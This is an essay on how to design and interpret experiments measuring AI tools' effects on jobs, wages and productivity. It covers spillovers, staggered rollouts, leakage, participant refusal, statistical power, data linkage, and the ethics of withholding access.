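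In the formula from the first section, the effect on the firms with access is $\tau = 10$ and the spillover is $s = -10$, so the comparison gives 10 − (−10) = 20. Correcting for the spillover would bring the estimate down to 10, the effect on the firms with access. This estimate still omits the other firms' losses, so it doesn't measure the effect on the whole market.

The difference of 20 customers gives a firm good reason to buy the tool, because it will have 110 customers with the tool and 90 without it. But a government that adds up those gains across firms will predict growth that won't happen.

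The same thing happens with jobs. Suppose each of the 200 firms starts with 50 workers:

| What happens | Workers per firm with access | Workers per firm without | Comparison | Change in total jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms with access cut 5 jobs each, and nobody rehires the workers | 45 | 50 | −5 | −500 |
| Firms with access cut 5 jobs each, and the other firms hire all the workers | 45 | 55 | −10 | 0 |
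| Firms with access win customers from the others | 52 | 45 | +7 | −300 |

The measured job loss is largest in the row where total employment does not change, because each displaced worker counts twice, once for leaving a firm with access and once for joining a firm without it. In the last row, the tool lets 52 people at each firm with access serve 110 customers, which used to take 55 people. Each firm without access loses ten customers and five jobs. Comparing the two groups therefore makes AI appear to create jobs, even though total employment falls by 3%.

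Gautier, Muller and colleagues, in *Estimating Equilibrium Effects of Job Search Assistance*, found a reversal like this in a Danish programme for unemployed workers that officials had tested with a randomized experiment. After the programme began, people in the experiment's regions who weren't in it found jobs more slowly, relative to workers elsewhere. A standard cost-benefit analysis favours the programme, but their model of the whole labour market implies that a large-scale version would reduce welfare.

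### Better cover letters, no more jobs

An AI product has produced a similar pattern. In April 2023 Freelancer.com, a website where employers hire people for short remote jobs, added a button that writes a cover letter from the job post. Only freelancers on the more expensive membership plans could use it. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) compared those freelancers with the rest, using 5.8 million applications for about 114,000 jobs.

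Access made a freelancer 5.2% more likely to hear back from an employer, but the researchers found no change in total interviews, total hires or wages. If employers contact no more people than before, access only shifts replies from some freelancers to others, and the 5.2% gap includes both the gains and the losses.

Part of the reason is that employers could no longer learn much from a tailored letter. The correlation between how closely a letter matched the job post and whether the employer replied fell by 52%, for letters written with and without the tool. Employers gave more weight to freelancers' past ratings instead. Freelancers who had always written careful letters by hand therefore lost an advantage, as did newcomers with few ratings.

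Neither piece of evidence is very strong. The 5.2% estimate is not robust to modest violations of parallel trends. The market totals come from a before-and-after comparison on a single website, a month after OpenAI released GPT-4. Cui, Dias and Ye call that result preliminary.

### Randomizing markets, then people

One remedy is to assign the tool to whole markets instead of individual firms. Suppose there are 200 separate towns, and every firm in 100 of them gets the marketing tool. Customers move only between firms in the same town, so the average firm has 100 customers in both groups of towns, and the comparison correctly gives an effect of zero. *Optimal Experimental Design for Staggered Rollouts* points out that assigning by market makes the sample much smaller. A zero is also ambiguous, because a useless tool and a tool that only moves customers between firms would both produce it.

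Randomizing in two stages separates these cases. The researcher first draws the share $p$ of each market that will get access, and then draws which units get it. Let $\bar Y_1(p)$ and $\bar Y_0(p)$ be the average outcomes of units with and without access in markets where the share is $p$. With some markets at $p = 0$, the data identify three effects:

- the gap within a market, $\bar Y_1(p) - \bar Y_0(p)$
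- the spillover onto units without access, $\bar Y_0(p) - \bar Y_0(0)$
- the effect on the whole market, $p\,\bar Y_1(p) + (1-p)\,\bar Y_0(p) - \bar Y_0(0)$

For the marketing tool at $p = 1/2$, these are 20, −10 and 0.

### Job placement in France

The best-known experiment of this kind studied a French programme in which the government hired private agencies in 2007 to help young graduates who had been out of work for at least six months. In *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (2012), Crépon, Duflo and colleagues sorted 235 local labour markets in about half of France into 47 groups of five similar areas. Within each group, they randomly assigned the areas to offer the programme to 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of eligible graduates. A second lottery chose which graduates received the offer.

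The main results cover 11,806 people who weren't working at the start. The table gives the effect on their chance of having a stable job (a permanent contract or one of at least six months) eight months later.

| Comparison | Effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| People offered the programme against others in the same areas | +2.5 |
| People not offered it, against people in areas without the programme | −2.1 |
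| People offered the programme against people in areas without it | +0.4 |

An ordinary experiment within each area would have found only the effect in the first row. The effect in the second row is significant only at the 10% level, and the one in the third isn't significant.

Fewer than half of those offered the programme took part, so the effects on participants are larger than the average effects across everyone offered it. For every 1,000 participants, 57 more had a stable job than among comparable non-participants in the same areas, but only 36 more than in areas without the programme. Areas with the programme had 2,300 eligible non-participants per 1,000 participants, and about 48 of those non-participants were without a stable job because of the programme. That is a net loss of 12 jobs, though the estimate is too noisy to rule out a small gain. The programme cost €585 more per person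 than the usual service, so €100,000 buys about ten extra jobs before subtracting displacement and none after. The participants' advantage had disappeared by twelve months.

Crépon and colleagues explain the displacement with a model in which firms can't quickly add managers or equipment, so each extra worker is worth less to them. When some people search more effectively, they fill vacancies sooner, but firms don't create enough new ones for everybody else. The model implies that displacement is worse in a slump. Consistent with this, non-participants' chance of a stable job fell by 7.7 percentage points in high-unemployment areas after the 2008 recession began, while elsewhere the fall wasn't significant. An AI tool could cause less displacement than job counselling, which only changes who gets hired, because the tool can raise what workers produce and so how many of them firms want.

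The study also shows that this design needs a lot of data. Displacement should have been worse where 75% of graduates got the offer than where 25% did, but the researchers couldn't detect a difference. Eligible graduates made up only 19% of young job seekers, so moving from 25% to 75% changed the share of all young job seekers with an offer by 9.5 percentage points. Displacement was also concentrated among men, which nobody had predicted and the researchers couldn't explain.

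### Advice that works until everyone has it

*The Direct and Indirect Effects of Online Job Search Advice* (Altmann, Glenny and colleagues, 2022) reports a Danish experiment that is closer to an AI release because it tested a digital tool. The experiment covered about 92,000 people on unemployment benefits, who had to log in to a government website every week. Some saw how many vacancies there were in their occupations, some got suggestions for other occupations, and some got both. The share who got advice varied by region.

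In regions where fewer than half of job seekers got advice, either kind raised recipients' hours and earnings by 8.5–9.5% over the following year. In regions where more than three-quarters got it, recipients did no better than the control group. An analysis that ignored these regional shares found small effects. Unlike in France, job seekers without the advice didn't lose out, and may even have gained. Recipients instead hurt each other's chances, because those with similar profiles got similar suggestions and applied for the same jobs.

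A company that had piloted this tool with a fifth of users would have predicted a gain of about 9% from a full release, but the real gain was close to zero. Chatbots could have the same problem if they give millions of job seekers similar advice.

### Watching the gap as access spreads

Companies that release a feature gradually already vary the share of people with access. LinkedIn typically gives a new feature to 1% of users, then 5%, 10%, 25% and 50%. If nobody's access affects anyone else, the gap in outcomes between users with and without the feature should stay about the same at each step.

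*Detecting Interference in A/B Testing with Increasing Allocation* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2022) tests for spillovers by checking whether the gap between users with and without a feature changes as more users get it. The test pairs each user who had the feature at two successive steps of the rollout with one who had it at neither, and calculates the difference within each pair at each step. Without spillovers, swapping the two steps for randomly chosen pairs should have no systematic effect, so the test does this many times and checks whether the real change in the gap is unusually large by comparison. In one experiment, LinkedIn improved the data used to target advertisements to some members. Those members at first attracted more advertisements than others, but the gap shrank as the feature reached more members, because total advertising budgets hardly grew. LinkedIn now runs the test after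 the 25% step to decide which features need a slower, more careful experiment.

The test assumes that outside events affect everyone equally and that earlier access has no effect on current outcomes. AI tools usually violate the second assumption because people get better at using them. Suppose an assistant lets a worker handle 1 more request a week in the first month of access and 3 more in the second. The gap between that worker and those without access triples as the share with access rises, so the test would wrongly indicate a spillover. Comparing cohorts that have each had access for one month would remove the effect of learning, but the later cohort may have a better product.

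It can also miss a spillover entirely. In the marketing example, suppose the firms with the tool always end up 20 customers ahead:

| Share of firms with the tool | Customers per firm with it | Customers per firm without | Gap | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 118 | 98 | 20 | 100 |
| 25% | 115 | 95 | 20 | 100 |
| 50% | 110 | 90 | 20 | 100 |
| 100% | 100 | – | – | 100 |

The gap never changes, so the test detects nothing, even though every customer a firm gains comes from another firm, as the last column shows.

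Cortez, Eichhorn and Yu (2022), in *Staggered Rollout Designs Enable Causal Inference Under Interference Without Network Knowledge*, estimate the effect of a full release without needing to know who influences whom. Let $F(p)$ be the average outcome of everyone, with or without access, when a share $p$ has access. The effect of a full release is $F(1) - F(0)$. They prove that $F$ is a polynomial in $p$ whose degree is the largest number of people whose access matters in combination. It is a straight line if each colleague's access adds a separate effect, and a quadratic if pairs matter jointly. The researcher fits the polynomial to the early steps of the rollout and extends it to $p = 1$.

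The extrapolation is fragile. Suppose the average is 100 with no access, 101.1 at 10% and 102.0 at 20%. A straight line through the first two points predicts a gain of 11 from a full release, but a quadratic through all three predicts a gain of 2. The quadratic estimate is

$$35F(0) - 80F(0.1) + 45F(0.2),$$

so a holiday that raises the last average by 0.1 adds 4.5 to the prediction. Cortez and colleagues assume that nothing but access moves the average between steps. That is plausible for a LinkedIn test lasting five days, but not for hiring over two years. *On Evolution-Based Models for Experimentation Under Interference* (2025) found the same weakness in related methods, which overestimated a weak effect when outcomes had a strong time trend. Boyarsky, Namkoong and Pouget-Abadie (2023), in *Modeling Interference Using Experiment Roll-out*, help with a different choice, which is how to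 model the spillovers. They score competing models on how well each explains the changes in outcomes during the rollout.

### The effect that period constants absorb

The marketing example also shows why standard regressions miss a market-wide effect. Let $p_t$ be the share of firms with access in period $t$, and add its effect on every firm to the usual model:

$$Y_{i,t} = \alpha_i + \lambda_t + \tau D_{i,t} + \gamma p_t + \varepsilon_{i,t}$$

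In the table above, $\tau = 20$ and $\gamma = -20$. Both $\gamma p_t$ and the period constant $\lambda_t$ are the same for every firm in a given period, so the regression can't separate them. It estimates their sum as a single constant and gives 20 as the effect of access, but the true effect of giving every firm access is $\tau + \gamma = 0$. The newer estimators have the same problem, because they subtract the change among firms without access, and that change includes $\gamma p_t$. A holdout in the same market doesn't solve the problem either.

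Randomizing regions measures the part of $\gamma$ that stays within a region, such as lower pay for local jobs. But some effects reach every region. An insurer with AI in one city can take customers in all the others, a national employer may have one pay scale, and a central bank sets one interest rate for the country.

Suppose half the regions get access, all regions are the same size, and employment ends up 2 percentage points higher where people have access. Any of these could have happened:

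| Regions with access | Regions without | Regional comparison | Whole country |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2% | 0% | +2 | +1% |
| +1% | −1% | +2 | 0% |
| 0% | −2% | +2 | −1% |

More regions would make the estimate of 2 more precise but wouldn't help anyone choose between the rows. Macroeconomists call this gap the missing intercept. Comparing whole countries could fill part of it, but there are few countries and each has its own shocks. The alternative is to model how the entire economy responds, as Gautier and colleagues did for Denmark, but the answer then depends on the model's assumptions. Funders are about to pay for many more AI trials, and *AI RCTs Are Booming* (2026), a note from the Center for Global Development think tank, argues that finding economy-wide effects will also take macroeconomic research.

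### Three shoppers in a hundred

How much a pilot reveals about a full release depends on how many people it included. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports seven randomized experiments at a large international shopping site in 2023 and 2024. A chatbot that answered pre-purchase questions raised sales by 16.3%, compared with an automatic message that no help was available. AI-assisted search and product descriptions raised sales by 2–3%, and AI-written advertising had no detectable effect. The researchers estimate that the treated purchasers in each experiment were less than 3% of the site's active shoppers.

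Such a small share makes the comparisons more trustworthy, since so few people can hardly change the stock or search results that everyone else sees. But the experiments then provide little evidence about what would happen if every shopper had these tools. If 3% of the firms in the marketing example have the tool, they gain 19.4 customers each and the others lose 0.6. Comparing the two groups gives an estimated gain of 20, which is close to the true gain for firms with access, but the gain from a full release is zero.

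Shoppers don't compete with each other as firms do, so the gains at the shopping site may hold up much better than that. It is unclear where the extra spending came from. If people spent less at other sites, the gains could shrink once those sites install chatbots too. Fang and colleagues estimate that the tools are worth about $5 per consumer a year, and say the long-run effect depends on whether the tools reinforce each other or competition erodes the gains. The site sells in more than 100 countries, so it could test part of this by randomly choosing countries where 25%, 50% or 100% of shoppers get a new tool. That would reveal effects within the site, such as sellers running out of stock, but not how competitors would respond.

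### Wages, prices and total employment

Researchers can test whether an assistant helps support workers resolve more requests by assigning it by lottery, if the workers work mostly alone. To measure effects on wages, prices and total employment, they need AI access to vary between markets, because AI can change these outcomes for users and non-users alike, as in the earlier example of a city's accountants. A firm without AI, for instance, has to match its competitors' price cuts or lose customers.

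There aren't many markets to randomize. The French study used 235 areas. *The more, the better?*, a registered Danish follow-up on job search advice, randomizes whether a low or high share of job seekers gets advice in each of the country's 98 municipalities. The United States has roughly 700 commuting zones. Suppose a company opens its product in half of them, which raises AI use there by 20 percentage points, and that using AI cuts employment by 2%. Employment in those zones then falls by 0.4%. If employment growth across zones has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points for unrelated reasons, the experiment would need about 780 zones to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall, more than the country has.

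Even these zones aren't fully independent, because many firms hire and sell across several of them. Remote work hardly has regional markets. Freelancer.com has users in 247 countries and territories, and a programmer in one can bid for a job in any other. But most freelancers look for work that matches their skills, so job categories could serve as the markets. Freelancer.com could have introduced its letter-writing tool in a random half of its categories and compared total hires and pay between the halves. This would have tested the market-wide effect better than comparing the months before and after the launch.

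## Practical limits: leakage, speed and statistical power

If Freelancer.com had withheld its letter-writing tool from half its job categories, freelancers in those categories could still have asked ChatGPT for a cover letter. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running trials of how language models change people's performance. One interviewee expected more cheating in these trials than in a drug trial, where a control patient probably can't get the drug.

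### Leakage: what control workers use instead

Leakage occurs when people in the control group use the product or a substitute for it. Let $v$ be the effect of the product on someone who uses it, compared with using no AI, and $w$ the effect of the substitute. A share $q$ of the group with access uses the product. The shares using only the substitute are $r_1$ in that group and $r_0$ in the control group. If the effects are the same for everyone, the difference between the groups is

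$$\text{ITT} = q\,v - (r_0 - r_1)\,w.$$

Suppose a company gives half its staff an assistant that raises output by 10%, while an ordinary chatbot raises it by 6%. In the group with access, 80% use the assistant and another 10% use a chatbot, so average output rises by 0.8 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 = 8.6%. In the control group, 50% use a chatbot, so average output rises by 0.5 × 6 = 3%. The measured effect of access is the difference, 5.6 percentage points, compared with 8 if nobody had a chatbot.

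Dividing 5.6% by the 80% who use the assistant gives 7%. This averages a 10% gain for the half of users who would otherwise have worked without AI and a 4% gain for the half who would have used a chatbot. The 7% is the right number for a company deciding whether to buy the assistant, but it understates AI's effect on output. Dividing instead by the gap in the use of any AI (90% against 50%) gives 14%, which is more than either tool achieves. Workers who switch from a chatbot to the assistant add to the 5.6% but not to the 40-point gap, so surveys have to ask which tool people use.

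Control workers may even have a better tool than treated workers. If the assistant adds 6% and the chatbot adds 10%, the formula gives only 0.8%, which could be misread as evidence that AI barely helps.

Recent surveys suggest that leakage will be large. In an Ipsos (2026) survey of 373 Americans who had used AI for work in the past week, a third used only a tool from their employer, half used only a personal subscription or free access, and 11% used both. In another Ipsos poll, for Google, only 27% of workers said their organization provides AI tools. Deloitte surveyed 25,000 British workers in May and June 2026 and found that British workers spend almost £1 billion a year of their own money on AI for work, and that almost a third use it without their employer knowing, according to Telecompaper's *New Deloitte study highlights scale of shadow AI use by UK workers*.

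The rate also depends on the task. In Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026), 57% of workers who design software or computer systems used AI for it, compared with 25% of those who maintain records. Some of these workers use a tool their employer provides, so the figures are only a rough upper limit on leakage. Even so, researchers should plan for much more leakage when testing a coding assistant than when running a trial in a records office.

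Leakage happens in controlled experiments too. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), 31% of control participants left the experiment's web page during the task. The researchers found direct evidence of AI use for 6% of the control group, and sudden jumps in word count suggested it for another 7%. This left a gap in AI use of about 70 percentage points between the treatment and control groups. If the control group's AI tools were as good as the treatment group's, a true effect of 10% would be measured as about 7%.

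Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested locked-down laptops, blocked websites, rewards for compliance, and an "amnesty" after the study letting participants admit AI use without penalty. These measures suit a laboratory better than an office. David Chismon of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre says organizations can't hope to block every AI tool, and Gloucestershire Police dismissed an employee who had used personal accounts to get around blocked sites (Claims Journal, *UK Workers Hide AI Use From Their Bosses, Deloitte Survey Finds*, 2026).

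In a year-long rollout, measuring leakage is more realistic than preventing it. An outside organization can ask both groups every quarter which tools they use, since workers may not tell their employer the truth. It also helps to study products that workers can't easily replace, such as an agent connected to the company's own files and customer records.

### Refusal: people who won't work without AI

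Workers who already rely on AI may decline to join a study that could take it away. METR (2026), a research organization that evaluates AI systems, had this problem when it repeated an experiment from early 2025. In the original experiment, it paid experienced open-source developers $150 an hour to work on their own projects. The developers listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

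METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. This time more developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Among those who joined, 30–50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

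The original developers finished tasks 18% faster with AI (interval from 38% faster to 9% slower), and the new recruits finished them 4% faster (15% faster to 9% slower). METR considers these results very weak evidence of the size of the speedup and thinks the true speedup is probably larger.

Randomization gives a fair comparison on the tasks that developers submit, but those tasks aren't typical. Suppose that AI cuts completion time by 10% on 70% of tasks and by 60% on the other 30%, for an average of 25%. If developers hold back all the tasks that AI speeds up most, the measured average will be 10%, however many developers take part.

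Developers were also less likely to finish tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. If developers abandon the hardest of these tasks, the ones they finish are easier than the tasks done with AI, which again makes AI look less useful. Developers also worked on something else while an AI agent ran, so they couldn't say how long each task had taken.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably deterred some people, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the refusal was due to AI. METR is now considering shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, and fixed tasks that developers can't choose. Another option is to randomize by developer, so that each uses AI for all of their work or none of it. METR expects that this would deter more developers and give less precise estimates. Fixed tasks look like the most reliable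 way to measure speed, but they don't reflect what developers do in their ordinary work.

Refusal is less of a problem in a staggered rollout, because the people waiting don't give up anything they already have. But volunteers can still differ from other workers. Dillon and colleagues report that in the randomized rollout of Microsoft 365 Copilot, each firm chose which workers to include and obtained any necessary consent. The results therefore describe the workers firms picked, mostly early to mid-career analysts, project managers and similar staff. An employer can reduce the problem by assigning whole teams and including everyone in the analysis, even those who ignore the tool. It should also record who declined before the draw, so that researchers can check whether those workers' output or pay already differed.

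### Speed: products that change faster than payrolls

Companies often end their experiments within weeks. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) studies a test at Alibaba in August 2024, in which customer service workers supervised an AI agent that handled some chats itself. The test ran for 17 days with 647 workers, and the company gave the agent to all workers the day after the test ended. The 680,676 chats were enough to measure how work on each chat changed, but a company is unlikely to change its staffing much in 17 days.

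Effects on firms take longer to develop and may change direction. After the GitHub contract reviews, the estimated fall in technical hiring was still growing in the fourth quarter. Goldschlag's *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, a report for the Economic Innovation Group think tank, describes research on American manufacturers whose productivity fell in the short term after they adopted AI and rose later. A six-month trial at such a firm could measure the fall and miss the later rise.

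Over a year or two, the product will change, or even disappear for a while, as Anthropic's Fable 5 did in June 2026. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees noticed that the same model had started to refuse more requests and that the earlier snapshot was no longer available. If everyone with access gets an update on the same day, the comparison with a holdout is still valid, but it estimates the effect of having a changing product over that period, not the effect of any one version. If some workers with access are on the old version and others on the new one, the estimate mixes the effects of the two versions in proportions that the researcher may not know.

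Random start dates can help to separate the product's improvement from people's learning. Suppose a company replaces version 1 with version 2 at the start of month 4:

| | Months 1–3 | Months 4–6 |
|---|---|---|
| First cohort | +4% | +8% |
| Second cohort | Waiting | +8% |
| Holdout | 0% | 0% |

Beginners in the second cohort gained 8% straight away, so the new version explains the whole rise in the first cohort's gain. If they had gained only 5%, the remaining 3 points would be due to the first cohort's extra practice. Without the second cohort, it would be easy to conclude that people need three months to learn the tool.

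A company can handle changes to the AI product by fixing the version, which makes the result easier to interpret and repeat. The people Paskov and colleagues interviewed want developers to guarantee a fixed version for the length of a study. A fixed version works well for a few weeks, but after 18 months the result describes an old product, and people limited to that product will have started using newer rivals.

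The company can instead study access to whatever version is current. This is better for measuring effects on hiring and pay, because most employers buy a subscription that improves over time. The company should log which version each unit had in each month, since the estimate applies to a particular sequence of versions and may not hold for later ones.

The company can also randomize upgrades. Everyone gets a basic version, and a lottery decides who gets each new release first. Nobody has to work without AI, so fewer should refuse to take part. However, a three-month head start is too short for hiring to respond. To study jobs, it is better to keep the same randomly chosen half of firms one release behind for two years. If each release cuts a firm's staffing needs by 1%, the needs of the two halves will differ by about 1% throughout, which gives payrolls time to adjust. This design measures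 the effect of being one release ahead, so it provides little information about the total effect of AI, and a 1% difference is hard to detect.

### Power: finding a 2% change in headcount

A 2% change in headcount is a realistic effect size to aim to detect, since the estimated fall in hiring after the GitHub contract reviews was equal to about 2% of headcount in a year.

Suppose that a lottery gives half the firms access, and that researchers compare the change in each firm's log headcount over the following year. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of that change across firms for reasons unrelated to AI, $\delta$ the effect of use, and $g$ the gap in AI use between the two groups. If control firms use the same kind of AI and firms don't affect each other, the number of firms needed is

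$$N = \frac{4\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{(g\,\delta)^2},$$

where 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level and 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting the effect. For $\delta = 0.02$, the total number of firms is:

| Standard deviation of headcount growth | Gap in use 100 points | 70 points | 40 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800 | 1,600 | 4,900 |
| 20% | 3,100 | 6,400 | 19,600 |
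| 30% | 7,100 | 14,400 | 44,100 |

The standard deviations are assumptions, and a company should replace them with figures from its own customers. A mix of small firms will probably be near the bottom row, because one resignation is a 10% fall in headcount at a firm of ten people.

Existing trials are far too small to measure effects on headcount. Headcount is measured per firm, and the Microsoft 365 Copilot rollout covered only 66 firms. If Microsoft had randomized whole firms, it could have reliably detected only a change of about 14% or more, assuming the middle standard deviation. The 16 trials that Paskov and colleagues discussed had a median of 110 participants. A trial of that size can reliably detect an effect of about half a standard deviation or more, so it could detect a large gain on a single task but not a small change in jobs.

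Adjusting for past growth, industry and region reduces the number of firms a study needs. If these explain 30% of the variation in headcount growth, the 3,100 firms in the table fall to 2,200. A longer study helps only if the effect grows. If growth in one year is unrelated to growth in the next, the variance doubles over two years. The study then needs about 1,600 firms if the effect also doubles, to 4%, but 6,300 if it stays at 2%.

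Choosing a different outcome, such as hiring instead of headcount, may help most. At a firm that hires a fifth of its staff every year, a 10% cut in hiring could reduce headcount by 2% within a year. About 1,100 firms would be enough to detect that cut in hiring under the assumptions in the earlier encouragement example.

Few academics could recruit even that many, but a large vendor may already have them as customers. One person interviewed by Paskov and colleagues called phased releases an underused opportunity that is cheap because companies often can't give a new technology to everyone at once anyway.

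### Linking access records to payrolls

Even with enough firms, researchers need to know who had access and when, and what happened to jobs and pay afterwards. The access data are in the vendor's logs, and the data on jobs and pay are in payroll or tax records. Vendors build customer databases for billing, so a database may show a firm's current plan but not its earlier ones. For a study, the vendor has to keep the start date each firm drew in the lottery, the date access actually began, the version of the AI the firm received, and the names of the firms that drew a late date or none.

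Public statistics can't fill the gap. Goldschlag notes that the US Census Bureau's Annual Business Survey covers at least 300,000 firms, but its data on AI use are two years old on release. The bureau's fortnightly survey is much faster, but only 10–15% of firms respond, and confidentiality rules remove about 28% of the state-level figures. Changes in wording also affect the results. In November 2025 the bureau replaced its question about AI "in the production of goods and services" with one about AI in any business function, and the reported share of firms using AI jumped from 10% to 17%. Goldschlag argues for more research on the underlying records of individual firms and workers, where causal effects are easier to find.

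The safest way to link the data is through a statistical agency. The vendor sends the agency its customers' tax numbers and randomly assigned access dates. The agency matches these to its own records and removes the tax numbers. Researchers then analyse the data on the agency's computers and take away only averages. To estimate the intention-to-treat effect, they need only the assigned dates from the vendor. To estimate the complier effect, they also need the date each firm first used the product. The vendor doesn't have to share anything that customers typed.

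Privacy law makes firms easier to study than workers. The EU's data protection regulation protects people's data, not companies', and it still applies to workers' records after a researcher replaces names with codes. Employees may feel unable to refuse their employer, so their consent is a weak legal basis for using their data. In the United States, research projects that use the Census Bureau's confidential records must benefit the bureau's programmes. Approval can take many months, so researchers should apply before the AI system is released.

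Matching errors make effects look smaller and harder to detect. If 10% of customers match to the wrong company, a true effect of 2% will look like 1.8%, and the study will need about 23% more firms to detect it as reliably. These errors often occur because a subsidiary buys the software while its parent company files the payroll. Vendors can avoid most of them by asking business customers, before the draw, for the tax number on their payroll filings.

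## The ethics of deliberately varying access

Random start dates and holdouts let researchers measure what an AI product does, but only because some people have to wait for it. Suppose a company that sells an AI assistant to businesses holds it back from a random half of its customers for a year, so that economists can compare hiring in the two halves. A waiting customer could object in four steps:

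1. Access to the assistant is a benefit.
2. Withholding a benefit harms those who go without it.
3. The company causes this harm for the sake of research.
4. The people harmed never agreed to it.

The objection to deliberately varying access is hard to answer if the product clearly helps, the company could sell it to everyone immediately, and the customers don't know about the study. Few AI releases meet all three conditions, and a careful company can avoid running one that does.

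### Does access help the people who get it?

Doctors who test a drug against a placebo face the same objection, and their usual answer is equipoise. *Equipoise* (London 2020) defines the term as uncertainty about the relative merits of a set of treatments or policies. In clinical research, this uncertainty must exist among experts, not just in one doctor's mind. If experts honestly disagree about whether a new drug is better than the old one, assigning a patient to either group doesn't put them at a known disadvantage.

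An AI product can pass this test for one outcome and fail it for another. Field experiments have found that customer support assistants greatly increase output, so a researcher can hardly claim to be uncertain about that effect. But researchers still disagree about the effects on jobs and pay, and evidence from GitHub's contract reviews suggests that firms with Copilot hired fewer junior programmers. A new graduate may therefore be better off if local employers have to wait for access. Workers who use the product can also be worse off, as Alibaba's best-rated support workers were when their ratings fell.

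Prost, Binik and colleagues (2015), in *Logistic, ethical, and political dimensions of stepped wedge trials*, interviewed researchers from six phased health programmes. Most already believed in what they were testing, and one said, "we thought it was good, but we didn't know how good". Prost and colleagues argue that such a trial can still satisfy equipoise, because experts may be unsure how large the effect is or whether it will appear in a particular setting. Taken literally, this argument would justify almost any trial, since some doubt about the size of an effect always remains. A stricter test is whether the result could change a decision, such as whether a government pays to retrain junior programmers.

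The philosopher Douglas MacKay adapted the clinical principle of equipoise to public policy in *The Ethics of Public Policy RCTs* (randomized controlled trials). MacKay compares what each group in a trial gets, including the control group, with the best proven policy that is morally and practically attainable and sustainable. Experts must either know that what the group gets is better than that policy or reasonably disagree about whether it is. So a control group that gets no cash grants isn't wronged if the government couldn't have afforded grants for everyone. Picchio's *What role should equipoise play in experimental development economics?* argues that MacKay's version avoids the difficulties of importing clinical equipoise into economics.

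MacKay's principle concerns governments, which owe their citizens certain things. A software company doesn't usually owe strangers its product. If it charges more than a firm can pay, or doesn't launch in a country, few people would say it had wronged anyone. Customers who have already paid, or who have built their work around the product, have a much stronger claim to access.

### Waiting that would have happened anyway

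Whether a delay harms a firm depends on when the firm would have got the product without the study. The Ottawa Statement, the 2012 ethics guidelines for health trials that randomize whole groups, applies the same test. Under one of its 15 recommendations, people in a control group must not lose effective care that they would have had without the trial (reproduced in Goldstein, du Toit and colleagues, 2025, *Gaps in the Ottawa Statement*).

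Suppose 900 firms want an assistant, and the company can set up 300 of them each quarter. If it serves 300 at once, 300 after three months and 300 after six, the firms wait 2,700 firm-months in total. Choosing the order by lottery doesn't change that total. If the company also withholds the assistant from 90 of the last 300 firms for another year as a holdout group, the study is responsible only for the 1,080 firm-months of waiting this adds.

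In 2008 Oregon had money to add only about 10,000 low-income adults to Medicaid, the public health insurance programme, and about 90,000 people joined the waiting list. Officials drew names by lottery because they thought it fair, so no one went without insurance for the sake of research. Economists then compared the winners with the losers and found that the winners used more health care, had less medical debt and reported better health.

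Mexico's Progresa programme paid poor rural families who sent their children to school and clinics. The government couldn't reach every village at once, so it used a lottery to choose which 320 of 506 villages would get payments from the spring of 1998. The other 186 waited until around the end of 1999. Comparing the two groups showed that the payments raised school enrolment, and this evidence helped persuade the next government to keep the programme.

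Philosophers generally consider lotteries fair when people have equal claims to something scarce, but the public may be less sure. In a survey for *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (2024), participants strongly disliked settling cases at random when equally good models disagreed. The paper suggests that the use of machine learning leads people to expect that a best answer can be found.

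Lotteries are also unfair when some applicants have a stronger claim to access than others. A hospital under cyberattack shouldn't have to enter a lottery against a marketing agency for a security model. A company can serve urgent cases first and draw lots among the rest, although the study then provides no evidence about the urgent cases. Scarcity justifies a lottery only if it is real, so a company with spare servers can't defend a holdout group by pointing to a queue it created.

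### When a delay becomes a denial

Researchers often defend stepped-wedge trials, in which every site eventually gets the treatment, by saying that nobody misses out. A trial among Swiss office workers, *A Multi-component Intervention (NEXpro) Reduces Neck Pain-Related Work Productivity Loss*, calls this an ethical advantage if the treatment does more good than harm. Prost and colleagues found the same reasoning in 13 of 31 articles on stepped-wedge trials from 2010 to 2014, and they reject it. If it is wrong to deprive a control group of something, they see no argument that makes it acceptable to do so temporarily. A stepped-wedge trial that takes longer than an ordinary one, or needs more participants, can also leave more people waiting for treatment.

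Later access doesn't excuse a wrongful delay, but it reduces the harm. For most people, going three months without an AI assistant is a much smaller loss than never getting one.

Some people, though, miss out entirely because access comes too late for them. *Ethical issues in the design and conduct of stepped-wedge cluster randomized trials* (Joag, Ambrosio and colleagues, 2019) describes a programme in Guatemala that gave 33 health centres better training for difficult births, one group of centres at a time. Every district eventually got the programme, but too late for mothers who had already given birth. In an AI rollout, the equivalents are a graduate looking for a first job that year, a temporary worker whose contract ends before the start date, and a small firm that closes before then.

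The better defence is that the company has already decided to release the product and can't do it all at once, so the remaining choice is whether to phase the release in a way that shows what the product does. Prost and colleagues consider this a powerful argument, yet only one of the 31 articles used it. Goldstein, Shaw and colleagues (2026) found in *Identifying ethical issues in stepped-wedge cluster randomized trials* that only 64 of 160 such trials explicitly justified the design.

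### People who object to the test but not to the policies

Adopting a policy for everyone without testing it also exposes people to unknown effects, but it seems to bother them less. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 studies with 5,873 participants. Each participant read about one decision: to adopt policy A, to adopt policy B, or to assign people to A or B at random and find out which works better.

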